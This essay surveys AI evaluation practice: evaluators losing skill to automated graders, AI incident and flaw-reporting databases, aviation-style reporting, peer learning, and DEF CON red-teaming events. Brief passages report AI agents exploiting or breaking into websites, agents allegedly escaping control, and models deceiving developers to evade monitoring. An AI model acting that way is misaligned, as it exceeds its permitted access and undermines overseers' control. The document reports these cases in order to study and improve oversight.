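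The researchers arrived in 2016 to study automation more broadly. They discovered by accident that experienced accountants were struggling to do the task by hand. From 25 interviews with 16 people, they worked out how the skill had disappeared:

1. **Reliance.** The software saved a great deal of time and its forms were correct, so queries from the tax office became rare.
2. **Complacency.** Because nothing went wrong, the accountants saw no reason to worry. One remembered that "you didn't have to think about anything at all".
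3. **Less awareness.** The software could display how it had reached a figure, but the accountants seldom looked.
4. **Less practice.** They stopped keeping up with tax law, and one often stopped listening during training sessions.
5. **Weaker checking.** They sent reports to the tax office without examining them, although they were legally responsible for the contents. When the office had a question, one accountant pasted in the reply that the software suggested.
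6. **More reliance.** As their skill declined, doing the task by hand became harder, which made the software even more attractive.

Nobody noticed the loss while the software was running, because the reports stayed correct. When the software was gone, the accountants had to go back to spreadsheets and relearn the task as they went. The colleague whose job had been to follow the rules and teach them to the others was unhappy with the decision and soon left.

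This firm lost the skill even though it had explanations, training and a designated expert, which are often recommended to prevent over-reliance on AI. Two of the accountants had joined at about the time the software arrived and had never known the task as well as their senior colleague, so part of the loss was skill they had never developed.

The study covers one firm and relies on people's memories, because nobody tested the accountants in 2008. The software also seems to have worked perfectly. Seven years of saved time may have been worth some painful relearning, and Rinta-Kahila and colleagues accept that people should let obsolete skills go. They object when workers remain responsible for a task they no longer understand. An evaluator who signed an AI grader's results without being able to check them would be in that position.

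Research on software that supports auditors' decisions suggests something similar. In a 1998 theory that Rinta-Kahila and colleagues build on, Arnold and Sutton predicted that people would rely on such software most when the task is complex, they know the program well and it suits how they think. Some later studies suggest that even very experienced auditors can lose skill by relying on the software, but few have measured the loss directly.

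A tool that improves novices' results now may hinder their learning. Bourke and Van Peursem describe a 1997 experiment in which auditors became better at distinguishing high from low fraud risk when they used an expert system, a program that imitates a specialist's reasoning. They thought auditors who had never encountered a fraud would benefit most. An employer who saw only the improved results could not tell whether those auditors were learning to recognize fraud or only to operate the program.

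### Lost skill or less effort?

Colonoscopy allows a more direct test because doctors count the adenomas they find, which are growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021 and then switched it on or off depending on the date. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced with those done without AI in the three months after.

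Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients (226 of 795) before the AI was introduced and in 22.4% (145 of 648) afterwards. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The 19 doctors had an average of 27.6 years' experience, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The study was observational, so something other than AI may have caused the decline. The later patients were slightly younger and included more men, though the decline remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. In Science Media Centre's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, notes that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, including those done with AI. Busier doctors may have searched less carefully. Osmani also doubts that anyone with almost three decades of experience could lose a skill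 in three months. The number of advanced adenomas (the ones most likely to become cancer) found per patient did not change.

A Norwegian trial found no such decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. They measured the share of patients in whom a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

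| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found no significant difference between either group's rate before using the AI and its rate afterwards. The trial could still have missed a moderate decline, since the confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28% to about 23%.

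Both results may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian ones had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade once doctors stop using AI. In that case, the Polish doctors had changed their habits rather than forgotten how to find adenomas, and a change of habit would be easier to reverse. But the loss would still affect patients examined on days without AI.

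AI may even help people learn this skill. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), doctors who trained with AI later did better on quality measures than those who trained without it. The comparison involved only six doctors, so differences in talent could easily explain the result.

### What evaluators can hand over

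Evaluators can safely lose some skills, such as adding up scores by hand or comparing a thousand doses with a table of limits, because a program does this reliably and a second program can check it. But they still need the skills to notice when an AI grader is wrong, including recognizing a dangerous answer that no rubric covers, judging how much harm it could do, and working out from the conversation why the AI gave it.

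The human labels that evaluators use to measure a grader's error rates depend on these skills. Suppose a grader checks 1,000 good answers and 100 bad ones, and wrongly flags 50 of the good answers and misses 10 of the bad ones, for 60 mistakes in all. If the people labelling the same answers can see the grader's verdicts and accept half of its mistakes, they will record only 30, and the evaluator will have less reason to check the grader. The understated error rates will also distort later results. If the grader then flags 8% of a new set of answers, the usual correction for its error rates will put the share of bad answers at 5.8%, when it is really 3.5%.

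The closest evidence on whether people defer like this comes from medicine. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews studies of doctors who used AI to make diagnoses. Their accuracy fell sharply when the AI's suggestion was wrong, and such suggestions misled even doctors trained in AI literacy. Sánchez warns that this evidence comes from single studies or studies with weak designs, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

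The strongest evidence for the opposite view, that automation frees experts for harder work, is a Swedish trial that Sánchez also describes. It randomly assigned about 106,000 women to have their mammograms read with AI support or in the usual way, in which each mammogram is read twice. AI support raised the number of cancers found from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and cut the reading workload by 44%. Cancers found between screenings were no more common with AI support, so detecting more cancers at screening did not mean missing others.

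This trial is much better evidence than the Polish study, and it shows that experts can do less of a task and get better results. But it compared two ways of reading mammograms and didn't test how well radiologists read alone after years of using AI. In breast screening, further tests and later diagnoses also show who was right, which is feedback AI auditors seldom get.

People and machines together have done less well in more open-ended work. Sánchez describes a randomized trial in which doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic cases and doctors without it scored 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, which suggests that people can trust a machine too little as well as too much. Evaluators of AI outputs also have reason to be modest about their own judgement, since GPT-5 outperformed the single checkers in Cecil and Freedman's study. The case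 for keeping human skill is that people may notice some of what an automated grader misses, even if they could not replace it.

Automation also frees experts for harder judgement only if their employer gives them harder cases. At the accounting firm, one accountant said the time saved could go into understanding the subject more deeply, but her colleagues used theirs to get through more work. The risk of losing skill grows when AI runs a whole audit. If an AI agent writes the questions, puts them to the chatbot, grades the answers and drafts the report, the evaluator gets no practice at any of these tasks and may end up only signing the result.

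### Keeping the skill in use

Doing some of the work unaided may not be enough to preserve skill. The Polish doctors performed nearly half of their colonoscopies without AI, and their detection rate still fell. If AI caused the decline, regular practice did not prevent it. An employer therefore has to give people unaided work and also measure how well they do it.

Blind re-grading is the simplest way to start. An evaluator grades a random sample of answers before seeing the grader's verdicts, then compares the two. The sample should include answers that the grader passed, since any errors it missed will be among them. Grading blind prevents the deference that made the grader above look twice as good as it was. Sánchez's review similarly recommends that doctors form their own view before consulting the AI, but presents this as a proposal that nobody has properly tested.

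Blind re-grading can be dull. In the earlier example of 1,000 answers, the grader flagged 80 and missed three or four bad ones among the other 920. Someone who read 100 of those 920 would have about a one in three chance of coming across a bad one. After several fruitless sessions, most people would start to skim.

Planting known errors among the answers helps with this, because there is always something to find. Airport X-ray machines do the same for screeners by occasionally adding the image of a weapon to the scan of a bag. Some of the planted errors should be ones the grader passes, because a checker who finds only what the grader has already flagged adds little. There also need to be enough planted errors to distinguish a real decline from chance. A fall from finding 16 of 20 to finding 12 of 20 could easily be chance, but a fall from 80 of 100 to 60 of 100 almost certainly isn't.

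Periodic manual audits let evaluators practise the rest of the job. A team might do one audit in ten without AI, from choosing the questions to writing the conclusion, and then run the automated audit on the same chatbot. The team can hand over more of the work if the AI finds everything the team found and more. If the AI misses a type of error that the team caught, the team knows what to fix in the grader. Had the accounting firm prepared one client's fixed-asset figures by hand each year, it would have discovered the problem before it gave up the software.

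Manual audits cost more than automated ones, and trainees probably need them most. An experienced evaluator who has relied on an automated grader for a year may regain their skill quickly, as the Norwegian results suggest, but someone who has only ever approved a grader's verdicts has no earlier skill to regain.

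## Can shared incident databases pass on what evaluators learn?

An evaluator who works on one company's chatbot mostly learns about that chatbot's failures. Evaluators could learn about failures elsewhere from shared databases, much as American pilots have learned from one another's mistakes since 1976. The main AI databases already hold thousands of cases, but most are harms reported in the news, and few are problems that testers found before release. Supporters of these databases have shown how evaluators could use them, but not that evaluators who do so find more errors.

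### Who reports AI failures, and who checks

Sean McGregor, a machine-learning researcher, began work on the AI Incident Database in late 2018 because companies kept repeating the same mistakes. Anyone can submit a source, such as a news article or a court filing, and human editors decide whether it describes an incident. The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) tells editors to check that there was a specific event, that an AI system helped cause it, that someone was harmed or nearly harmed, and that the evidence supports all this. The editor then writes a description of about 500 characters and tags the system, its developer, its user and the people harmed. Editors don't investigate whether the allegations are true, which is why so many incident titles include "reportedly" or "allegedly".

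In May 2026 the AI Incident Database held 6,173 reports, often several about the same incident. By mid-November the incident numbers on its home page had reached 1828.

Suppose the pharmacy's chatbot produces an answer telling a customer to take 2,000 mg of paracetamol. If the customer follows it and falls ill, that is an incident. If a pharmacist overhears and stops the customer in time, it is a near harm, which editors also record. If the chatbot's own filter blocks the answer, it usually counts as neither, because a built-in safeguard worked as designed. Editors also normally leave out wrong answers that an evaluator finds in a test. These rules suit a record of real-world harm, but they exclude most of what evaluators discover. Incident 1828 is an exception because the test affected outsiders. AI agents run by the testing firm Trajectory Labs tried to exploit the website of Epoch AI,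 a research group.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) uses software instead of volunteers to track AI incidents. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the system searches a news service that processes over 150,000 articles a day. One language model discards events that look irrelevant, and a larger one labels the rest as incidents, which caused harm, or hazards, which could plausibly cause it. A third model writes the summary and tags. The OECD does not verify the news reports, and it warns that articles appearing more than four days after an event are likely to become a separate entry. It is still developing a way for people to submit incidents themselves.

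The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 18,935 entries on 12 November 2026, roughly ten times as many as the AI Incident Database. Much of the difference probably comes from the monitor's looser criteria. The monitor's software labelled an airline's plan to cut 850 jobs an incident, and a dispute over Chinese parts for American data centres a hazard. An editor at the AI Incident Database would probably reject the data-centre entry because nothing had happened to anyone.

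MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, set up a more private exchange in 2024. According to MITRE, anyone can submit an incident, and a community of trusted contributors receives anonymised data. Outsiders therefore cannot count the records. MITRE (2024) based the records on STIX, a format that security teams already use to share information about attacks. MITRE (2025) announced plans that included reports of weaknesses that others could verify and reproduce, which would be more useful to a tester than a news story.

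### Reporting a flaw before it hurts anyone

Flaws include problems that have not harmed anybody, so flaw reports suit evaluators' findings better than incident reports do. Longpre and Appel (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, summarise a proposal by 34 specialists in machine learning, law, security and policy. A tester would fill in a standard report naming the system, describing the flaw and explaining how to reproduce it. If the flaw concerned the system's outputs, the tester would also state how often the bad output appeared. For the pharmacy's chatbot, another evaluator would learn far more from "recommended 2,000 mg in 6 of 100 attempts" than from "recommended an overdose".

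The proposal also calls for a "safe harbour", a promise by developers not to take legal action against researchers who follow the developers' testing rules. Collecting a chatbot's answers automatically, for example, might break a company's terms of service. A coordination centre would pass each report to every company affected, because a flaw in one model is often present in others.

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 reporting systems and found that only three accepted anonymous reports. The forms had between seven and 53 fields. After consulting 49 experts, the researchers built a single form with six required fields that can produce one report for many recipients. It went online in July 2026 as a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026, *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*). One recipient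 is the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, where security experts review each report and, if warranted, arrange for the affected developers to be told about the flaw.

| Collection | Who reports | Who checks | How entries are classified | Size in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Anyone with a source | Human editors | Editors add tags, and researchers add separate taxonomies | Incident numbers up to 1828 |
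| OECD monitor | Software gathers news | Language models | Models apply the OECD's definitions and tags | About 18,935 entries |
| MITRE's incident sharing | Anyone | MITRE anonymises the data for its members | A standard security format | Not openly listed |
| FLARE-AI | Anyone who finds a flaw | The organisations that receive the report | The reporter answers a few sorting questions | Demonstration only |

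### What pilots tell NASA

In the autumn of 1974 a United Airlines crew approaching Washington misunderstood how low they could safely fly and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots, but nobody warned other airlines. About six weeks later, a TWA crew made much the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded by asking for confidential reports of such errors. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 the Aviation Safety Reporting System opened under NASA, which knows aviation well but cannot punish pilots. It has since received more than two million reports.

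A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or cabin crew member fills in a form describing what happened, with their name and telephone number on a detachable strip. Analysts, many of them retired pilots and controllers, read the report and look first for dangers that need quick action. If something is unclear, an analyst can phone the reporter to ask, for example, what the crew thought an instruction meant. NASA then date-stamps the strip, returns it as the reporter's only proof of having reported, and removes details that could identify anyone. It usually does this within about three days if it needs no more information. The anonymous account goes into a public database.

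When a report reveals a continuing danger, such as a confusing runway sign, NASA alerts the FAA or whoever else can fix it, but can't order a repair. NASA also publishes a monthly newsletter, *CALLBACK*, where pilots and mechanics can read their colleagues' accounts.

Reporters get limited immunity as well as confidentiality. The FAA will not fine them or suspend their licences for a violation if they reported it to NASA within ten days, did not commit it deliberately, and have not been found to have committed another in the past five years. These protections do not cover crimes, accidents or a lack of competence. If the FAA learns of a violation from another source, it can still record it, but it can't use the report to NASA as evidence.

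Copying this for AI would require offering evaluators something different, because they have no licence that a regulator could promise not to suspend. They are more likely to fear losing their job, breaching a confidentiality agreement or being sued by a developer. A safe harbour would help outside researchers with the risk of lawsuits, but a company's own testers would need protection from their employer. The neutral recipient would be easier to copy. NASA notes in a filing about its forms that individuals submit the reports, not businesses, although airlines that already collect reports can transfer them electronically. An AI equivalent could likewise accept a tester's report without the company's approval.

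### Defects and near misses

MITRE also runs CVE, the best-known public list of weaknesses in software. Each entry describes a defect in particular versions of a program, so a company can check whether it uses one of those versions and install the fix. This works well because the defect is in the code even if nobody has exploited it yet.

Kornilova, McGregor and Atherton (2026) argue in *Matching Incidents to Use Cases* that many AI failures are different because they arise only when someone uses a system for something it handles badly. If the pharmacy's chatbot states the maximum adult dose and a parent gives that dose to a child, there may be no single defect to list, because the model and the leaflet both contain the right number. The TWA crash was similar, because the aircraft worked and the crew misunderstood what they had been told. A near-miss report can describe such circumstances,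 including what people believed at the time.

Lists of defects still suit some AI failures, such as a string of characters that reliably makes a model ignore its safety rules. AI companies may soon record more near misses. In August 2026 the Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition of over 120 organisations, announced a scheme that requires members to report security incidents involving AI agents, including near misses. Internet Info Agency (2026) reports that members must also preserve the prompts and records of the agent's actions. Evaluators could use that material to reconstruct failures, if the alliance let them see it.

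### What companies have to report

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to national authorities, such as a death, serious harm to health or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. Providers normally have up to 15 days after learning of the incident, 10 if someone has died and 2 if the incident seriously disrupts critical infrastructure. If the pharmacy's chatbot counted as a medical device, its maker would report a harmful dose under the separate rules for those devices.

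The Act set Article 73 to start on 2 August 2026. But in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, in most cases to as late as December 2027. Article 73 has little to apply to until those rules take effect.

California's SB 53, in effect since 1 January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to alert an authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These incidents include losing control of a model, if this injures or kills someone. A model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring also counts if it makes a catastrophe materially more likely, unless it happens in a test designed to provoke such deception. The law, like the AI Incident Database, therefore leaves out some of what evaluators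 find.

The reports are exempt from California's public records law. The state must produce an anonymised summary each year, but only from January 2027, so evaluators had no official summary to study in the law's first year. In June 2026, *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (McGregor, 2026) stated that neither law yet had the infrastructure to collect, analyse and distribute reports on a large scale.

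More reporting duties may follow. A bill introduced in the US Congress that month, H.R. 9333, would define types of AI incident and create a path to federal reporting. In November, after an OpenAI agent broke into a government health website, Australia's prime minister announced a regulator that would require rapid incident reports. Legislators will have to choose their own definitions, because as of July 2025 experts had not agreed on what an AI "incident" is, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025).

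Companies know the most about their own failures but have good reason to keep quiet. McGregor says that people suing a company could use its frank record of harm as evidence. The threat is real, since California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over 80 incidents in which the company allegedly lost control of its agents (Linford, 2026, *California takes OpenAI's AI agent testing to court*). But McGregor also told Bloomberg Government that without good government statistics, people will blame careful companies for harm caused by careless ones (*Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support*).

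McGregor wants AI to adopt aviation's "blameless" culture, in which the first failure is a chance to learn. That is sensible if it works as it does in aviation, where the FAA waives some penalties against individuals but accident victims can still sue the airline. Giving AI companies immunity from lawsuits would go much further, and could leave a patient harmed by an AI system without compensation. Dixon and Frase favour combining compulsory, voluntary and public reports in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (2024). Under this approach, companies would have to disclose the worst harm, while individual testers could report near misses in confidence.

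### Why counts mislead

Suppose a database has 30 reports of wrong doses from chatbot A, which has 10 million users, and 10 from chatbot B, which has 1 million. Chatbot B seems more than three times as dangerous:

Reports about A = 30 / 10 million = 3 per million users

Reports about B = 10 / 1 million = 10 per million users

But suppose people report only 5% of A's incidents and 50% of B's:

Incidents at A = 30 / 0.05 = 600, or 60 per million users

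Incidents at B = 10 / 0.50 = 20, or 20 per million users

Chatbot A could be three times as dangerous as chatbot B and still have fewer reported incidents, because B may have a prominent button for reporting mistakes while A's users have to find an email address. Collecting more reports would make the misleading comparison look more certain without correcting it. A buyer who relied on the raw counts would also punish B's maker for making mistakes easy to report.

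An auditor could estimate the reporting rate by reading a large random sample of conversations. If the sample contained 40 harmful answers and customers had reported two of them, the rate would be about 5%. The number of users is also a crude measure of exposure, since one person may ask one question a year and another ten a day.

Incident counts can mislead because they depend on where editors look. The AI Incident Database added 148 incidents between May and July 2026, and at least 15 of them came from Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people. Atherton (2026) explains in *AI Incident Roundup* that reports about fake videos in Kosovo's election prompted a search through older local news. The editor's search produced the cluster, so it does not show that Kosovo has more AI failures than other countries.

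Public databases also contain only a small part of what companies know. In September 2026, *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands* (Marcus, 2026) relayed a report by the news site Axios that AI companies had recorded at least tens of thousands of security incidents involving agents, most of them not known to have caused harm. The companies probably define incidents more broadly than the AI Incident Database does, but a gap this large suggests that evaluators outside these companies see few of the near misses.

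### Do evaluators design tests from past incidents?

Kornilova and colleagues give the clearest account of how incident databases might pass on what evaluators learn. If an evaluator searches for incidents involving the same model, a popular model will return many irrelevant ones, and the search may miss the most useful example because it involves a different model. Trustible, a company that sells software for managing AI risks, therefore compares what systems are meant to do.

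A language model reads each incident report and writes a short statement of the system's purpose, as someone might have written it before the system went wrong. Another summary describes the company's planned system in the same way. Software then converts the summaries into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and finds the incidents involving systems with the most similar purposes. The pharmacy could describe its chatbot as "answering customers' questions about medicines" and find a hospital chatbot's mistake, even though the two chatbots used different models.

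This is a practical way to find ideas for tests, but Kornilova and colleagues do not report whether it led anyone to write a better test or find another error. Kornilova works for Trustible, which sponsors the database but did not pay for the article. The language model may describe a system's purpose wrongly, and a system may still be unsafe if the search finds no similar incident. McGregor says the database has helped thousands of researchers, educators and engineers build better and safer systems, but gives no figures for errors found or harm avoided.

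Some evidence about novices comes from a 2023 study by Michael Feffer, Nikolas Martelaro and Hoda Heidari of a university class in which students explored the AI Incident Database. The students came away with a better sense of how serious and widespread AI harms are, and felt more urgency about preventing them. This is encouraging, but the study did not test whether they got better at finding faults.

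Researchers could test how an incident database affects what trainees notice by giving only half of them access to it, then asking all of them to find planted errors. If the trainees with access found more of the errors that resembled past incidents but fewer of the new ones than the other trainees did, the database would be narrowing their attention.

### Cases to study and categories to distrust

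Shared incident databases may somewhat narrow what evaluators look for. Lists of red flags made financial auditors less suspicious of companies that were committing fraud, and a database's categories could have the same effect. Of the 148 incidents added between May and July, 27 involved scams and impersonation, 25 involved political influence, and 11 involved chatbots and self-harm, violence or dangerous advice. An evaluator who set priorities from these totals might spend too little time checking whether a chatbot asks about liver disease. Newspapers rarely report that kind of error because the patient doesn't know which question the chatbot failed to ask.

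Categories can also make uncertain facts look settled. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) examined more than 750 incidents and two ways of classifying them, and concluded that some uncertainty about cause and severity is unavoidable. For example, a news report may establish that a patient took too much paracetamol after using a chatbot, but not whether the model or its search system produced the wrong dose. An evaluator who reads only the incident's categories would not learn that the cause is uncertain.

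Making categories easy to replace is safer than doing without them, since related cases would be hard to find among thousands of unsorted reports. The AI Incident Database has experimented with using language models to sort old incidents under new categories, so editors would not have to keep an outdated scheme just because reclassifying everything by hand would take too long. People would need to check a sample of the results, since a model could repeat the same mistake across the whole collection.

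Trainees could learn more from the cases if they saw the categories last. A teacher could first show them only the system's original purpose, using summaries like Trustible's, and ask what they would test. The trainees would then read what went wrong and discuss why they had missed it. This would give them practice at anticipating failures, which is closer to an evaluator's job than memorizing past ones. The teacher would also need to include systems that worked well, or trainees might learn to expect every system to fail.

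Most incident records are poor material for teaching judgement because they describe the harm, not how a tester might have found the problem beforehand. One possible remedy is to follow NASA's example of calling people who report incidents. When an evaluator submits a new flaw, an experienced colleague could call to ask what first seemed odd, which questions led nowhere and why the evaluator kept trying. Adding the answers to the record would show novices how someone searched, as well as what they found. The calls would take skilled people's time, which may be harder to find than money for another database.

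## How do evaluators learn from one another without a licensing body?

AI evaluation has no common entry requirement, so evaluators learn much of the work from colleagues, workshops and shared software. Photocopier technicians and software testers have also learned this way, and one company measured what its technicians gained. Peer learning can spread new knowledge quickly, but it works best when people can talk freely about their work, which many AI evaluators can't do.

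### Starting at the edge of the work

Jean Lave and Etienne Wenger popularized the term "community of practice" in 1991 with a book on apprenticeship among midwives, tailors, butchers and naval quartermasters. Brand writes in *The Soul of Maintaining a New Machine* that newcomers to these trades first watched, then did simple routine tasks, and took on harder ones as they showed promise. Lave and Wenger called this "legitimate peripheral participation". The newcomers have an accepted place and do real work, but only where a mistake does little harm.

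A new evaluator testing a pharmacy's chatbot might start by labelling answers beside a pharmacist, then write a few test questions, and later decide which odd results to pursue. The early tasks contribute to the audit and show the newcomer what experienced colleagues think is worth reporting.

In a 1998 book, Wenger defined a community of practice as a group whose members deal with one another regularly, pursue a common undertaking, and share words, tools and stories. *What are communities of practice?* (Cox, 2005) reproduces Wenger's 14 signs of such a group, including that members know who can help with what and can raise a problem without a long introduction. They don't have to like one another. By this test, three evaluators at different firms who regularly phone each other about strange results may be a community of practice, but 5,000 evaluators who only receive the same newsletter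 are not.

Cox points out that Lave and Wenger explain how a group passes on an established skill better than they explain how it develops a new one. This matters for AI evaluation, where some methods go out of date within months. Brown and Duguid (1991) came closer to the problem in *Organizational Learning and Communities-of-Practice* by examining how real work differs from what manuals describe. They argued that colleagues improvise solutions when the official instructions fail.

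Communities of practice can also serve their own interests. *Understanding Communities of Practice* (Nicolini, Pyrko and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 263 articles and found that researchers treat these communities as places to learn, sources of innovation, or a means of defending control over a field of expertise. A group of evaluators could train its newcomers well and still dismiss anyone who uses different testing methods.

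### A fault the manual missed

Brown and Duguid took their evidence from Julian Orr, an anthropologist at Xerox's research centre, PARC, who studied the company's photocopier technicians in the 1980s. Xerox gave the technicians manuals that worked like decision trees. They ran a test, followed the branch that matched the result, and replaced a part. The engineers who designed the machines had helped write the manuals, but could not cover faults that appeared later. Customers also caused about half the problems, for instance by loading paper with the curl facing the wrong way.

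Brand retells a story that one technician told his colleagues. Xerox had improved a circuit board so that a short circuit in a part called a dicorotron no longer burned out the board. Instead, the copier crashed and displayed the code E053. The manual's entry for E053 listed several parts to replace, but not the dicorotron. The technician and a colleague spent four hours looking for the fault. Eventually they ran the machine long enough for a second code, F066, to appear. The entry for F066 led them to a dead dicorotron, and the copier worked once they replaced it.

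A manual could have included the advice to check the dicorotron, but the story also showed which clue was misleading, which one appeared only sometimes, and why it was worth making the machine fail again. A colleague could use that reasoning on a different fault. An evaluator might similarly describe spending an afternoon blaming a model for a wrong dose before finding that the pharmacy's leaflet was out of date.

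Technicians also told stories when they were stuck. According to Orr, as quoted by Cox (2007) in *Reproducing Knowledge*, recalling similar cases helped them see the facts in a new way. Listeners knew the teller's reputation, so they could judge how far to trust the account.

Little of this knowledge was tacit in Polanyi's strict sense, because the technicians could put it into words. They just needed someone to tell, and the manuals had no place to record it.

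### From breakfast stories to a database

A story might reach 10 or 15 colleagues, but Xerox had about 24,000 technicians, according to destinationCRM's *Xerox's Field Techs Share Tips Globally*. PARC first tried to help them with an expert system. Technicians who saw it in 1991 called it ingenious but said it covered only common faults they could already fix. PARC's researchers then built Eureka, a database whose entries the technicians wrote.

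To submit a tip to Eureka, a technician described a problem, its cause and its solution. A local expert helped to improve the tip, and then other technicians and engineers checked it, removed duplicates and consulted specialists about anything doubtful. Xerox's French division offered to pay for tips, but the technicians helping to design Eureka refused because they feared that payment would encourage quantity over quality. They asked for their names on the tips instead.

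The designers tested an early version of Eureka in France by giving it to 40 technicians and comparing them with 40 similar technicians without it. After two months, the first group spent about 10% less on parts and about 10% less time on repairs, with no significant difference on other measures. Xerox France then gave Eureka to all 1,300 of its technicians. Within a year they were adding about one approved tip a day, and a fifth of them had contributed. In Canada, the database soon held 1,900 tips on 76 products, and maintenance costs fell by 5% to 8%. Eureka eventually reached all 25,000 technicians worldwide.

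The French comparison is stronger evidence than anyone seems to have for communities of AI evaluators, because it had a control group and measured the work itself. But the comparison lasted only two months and was run by Eureka's own designers, and the technicians who received Eureka also received training. Brand doesn't mention random assignment, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

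Cox (2007) argues that Eureka also lost much of what Orr had found valuable. People no longer worked out an answer together, and the tips left out the customers and the history of each machine.

| | Manual | Story | Eureka tip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author | Designers and managers | The technician who solved the problem | A technician, after review by colleagues and engineers |
| Content | Steps for known faults | Strange faults, with false leads and the customer's part | Problem, cause and solution |
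| Audience | All technicians | 10 to 15 colleagues | Up to 25,000 technicians |

Xerox also gave technicians radios so they could keep talking while they worked alone. Five teams in Colorado tried them first, and their managers agreed not to listen. The technicians reported that the radios helped with diagnosis, morale and training newcomers. Head office concluded that it could employ fewer technicians. Years later, technicians still named the radios and the Eureka database as the two best things Xerox had given them, which suggests that the database had not replaced conversation.

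Cox (2005) doubts that the Xerox case is typical, because the manuals were unusually poor, management threatened the technicians' status, and the technicians had time to meet unsupervised. AI evaluators also face failures that no manual covers, but they may have fewer chances to discuss them than the technicians, who all worked for the same company and so had few secrets to keep from each other.

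### Workshops for testers

Software testers organized their own meetings to learn from testers at other companies. In the 1990s Cem Kaner and Brian Lawrence started the Los Altos Workshop on Software Testing because they thought testers had no good way to challenge one another's claims. Readers could not question the author of a book, and conferences packed in too many short talks. The new meetings had fewer than 25 people and kept out sales pitches, according to DevelopSense. A tester would describe a real project, and the others would ask questions with a facilitator's help.

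The format spread to other cities and subjects. A London version reserves two places for people with less than two years' experience, who participate fully but don't have to give a talk (Workroom Productions publishes its rules). This is close to Lave and Wenger's idea, since newcomers hear experts disagree before they have to defend their own work. *WAIT #3 Call For Participation* (Bach, 2025) applies the format to AI, inviting up to 20 people who have systematically tested an AI system or used AI in testing.

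AgileConnection's *Weekend Engagement* describes how four testers in Bangalore began testing software together in their spare time for practice and invited others to join. They chose open-source products that would push people beyond what they were comfortable testing, and each developer had to agree in advance that the group could publish its reports. AI evaluators could easily do the same with models whose weights anyone can download.

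The workshops also improved formal teaching. In *Updating BBST to Version 4.0*, Kaner credits them with helping to expand and update his BBST courses on software testing. The Association for Software Testing, a non-profit that Kaner helped found, has taught these courses online. Students do practical assignments and review one another's work, and the course on reporting bugs uses reports from a real open-source project. Many of the people involved opposed the official certificates but still saw a need for structured courses and assessment.

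No one seems to have tested whether people who attended the workshops went on to find more faults. If they did, the workshops might not be the reason, because testers who give up a weekend to discuss testing are probably already keener than average.

### What hackers learned at DEF CON

The best-known public gatherings of AI testers took place at DEF CON, a hacking convention in Las Vegas. Leading AI companies supplied models for an event there in August 2023, which Mislove (2023) called the first public red-teaming event of its kind in *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks*. OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* reports that 2,244 people tested eight models over two and a half days. According to Business Wire's *More Than 2200 Participants Exchange More Than 165000 Messages*, they worked on 21 challenges and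 exchanged 164,208 messages with the models, or about 73 each.

The participants included 220 community college students and other people from groups that technology companies seldom involve early on. They needed no programming skills because they attacked the models with words. Taking part was a good introduction, but 73 messages are too few to learn how to investigate a failure thoroughly.

The 2024 event was smaller and more demanding. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger et al., 2024) describes how 495 participants tested OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, and submitted 200 reports. Participants had to show that the model's behaviour contradicted a claim in its documentation. A panel that included staff from OLMo's safety programme judged whether each problem was important, well supported and inconsistent with the documentation. The panel paid out $7,400.

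Most hackers were used to conventional security, where one successful attack proves that a weakness exists. A language model sometimes fails by chance, so a single failure may not contradict its documentation. Suppose that, according to the documentation, a model refuses 95% of harmful requests. One failure in 20 typical requests would be unsurprising, but five or more would occur only about 0.3% of the time if that figure were correct, so they would be good evidence that it is wrong. The requests must be typical, because a hacker who tries only the most devious ones learns little about the average refusal rate.

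One security engineer began by submitting single prompts that had produced harmful answers, and was frustrated when the judges wanted more. After several conversations with them, he learned to show that a failure was systematic. He eventually won $2,350, including a prize for the best body of work.

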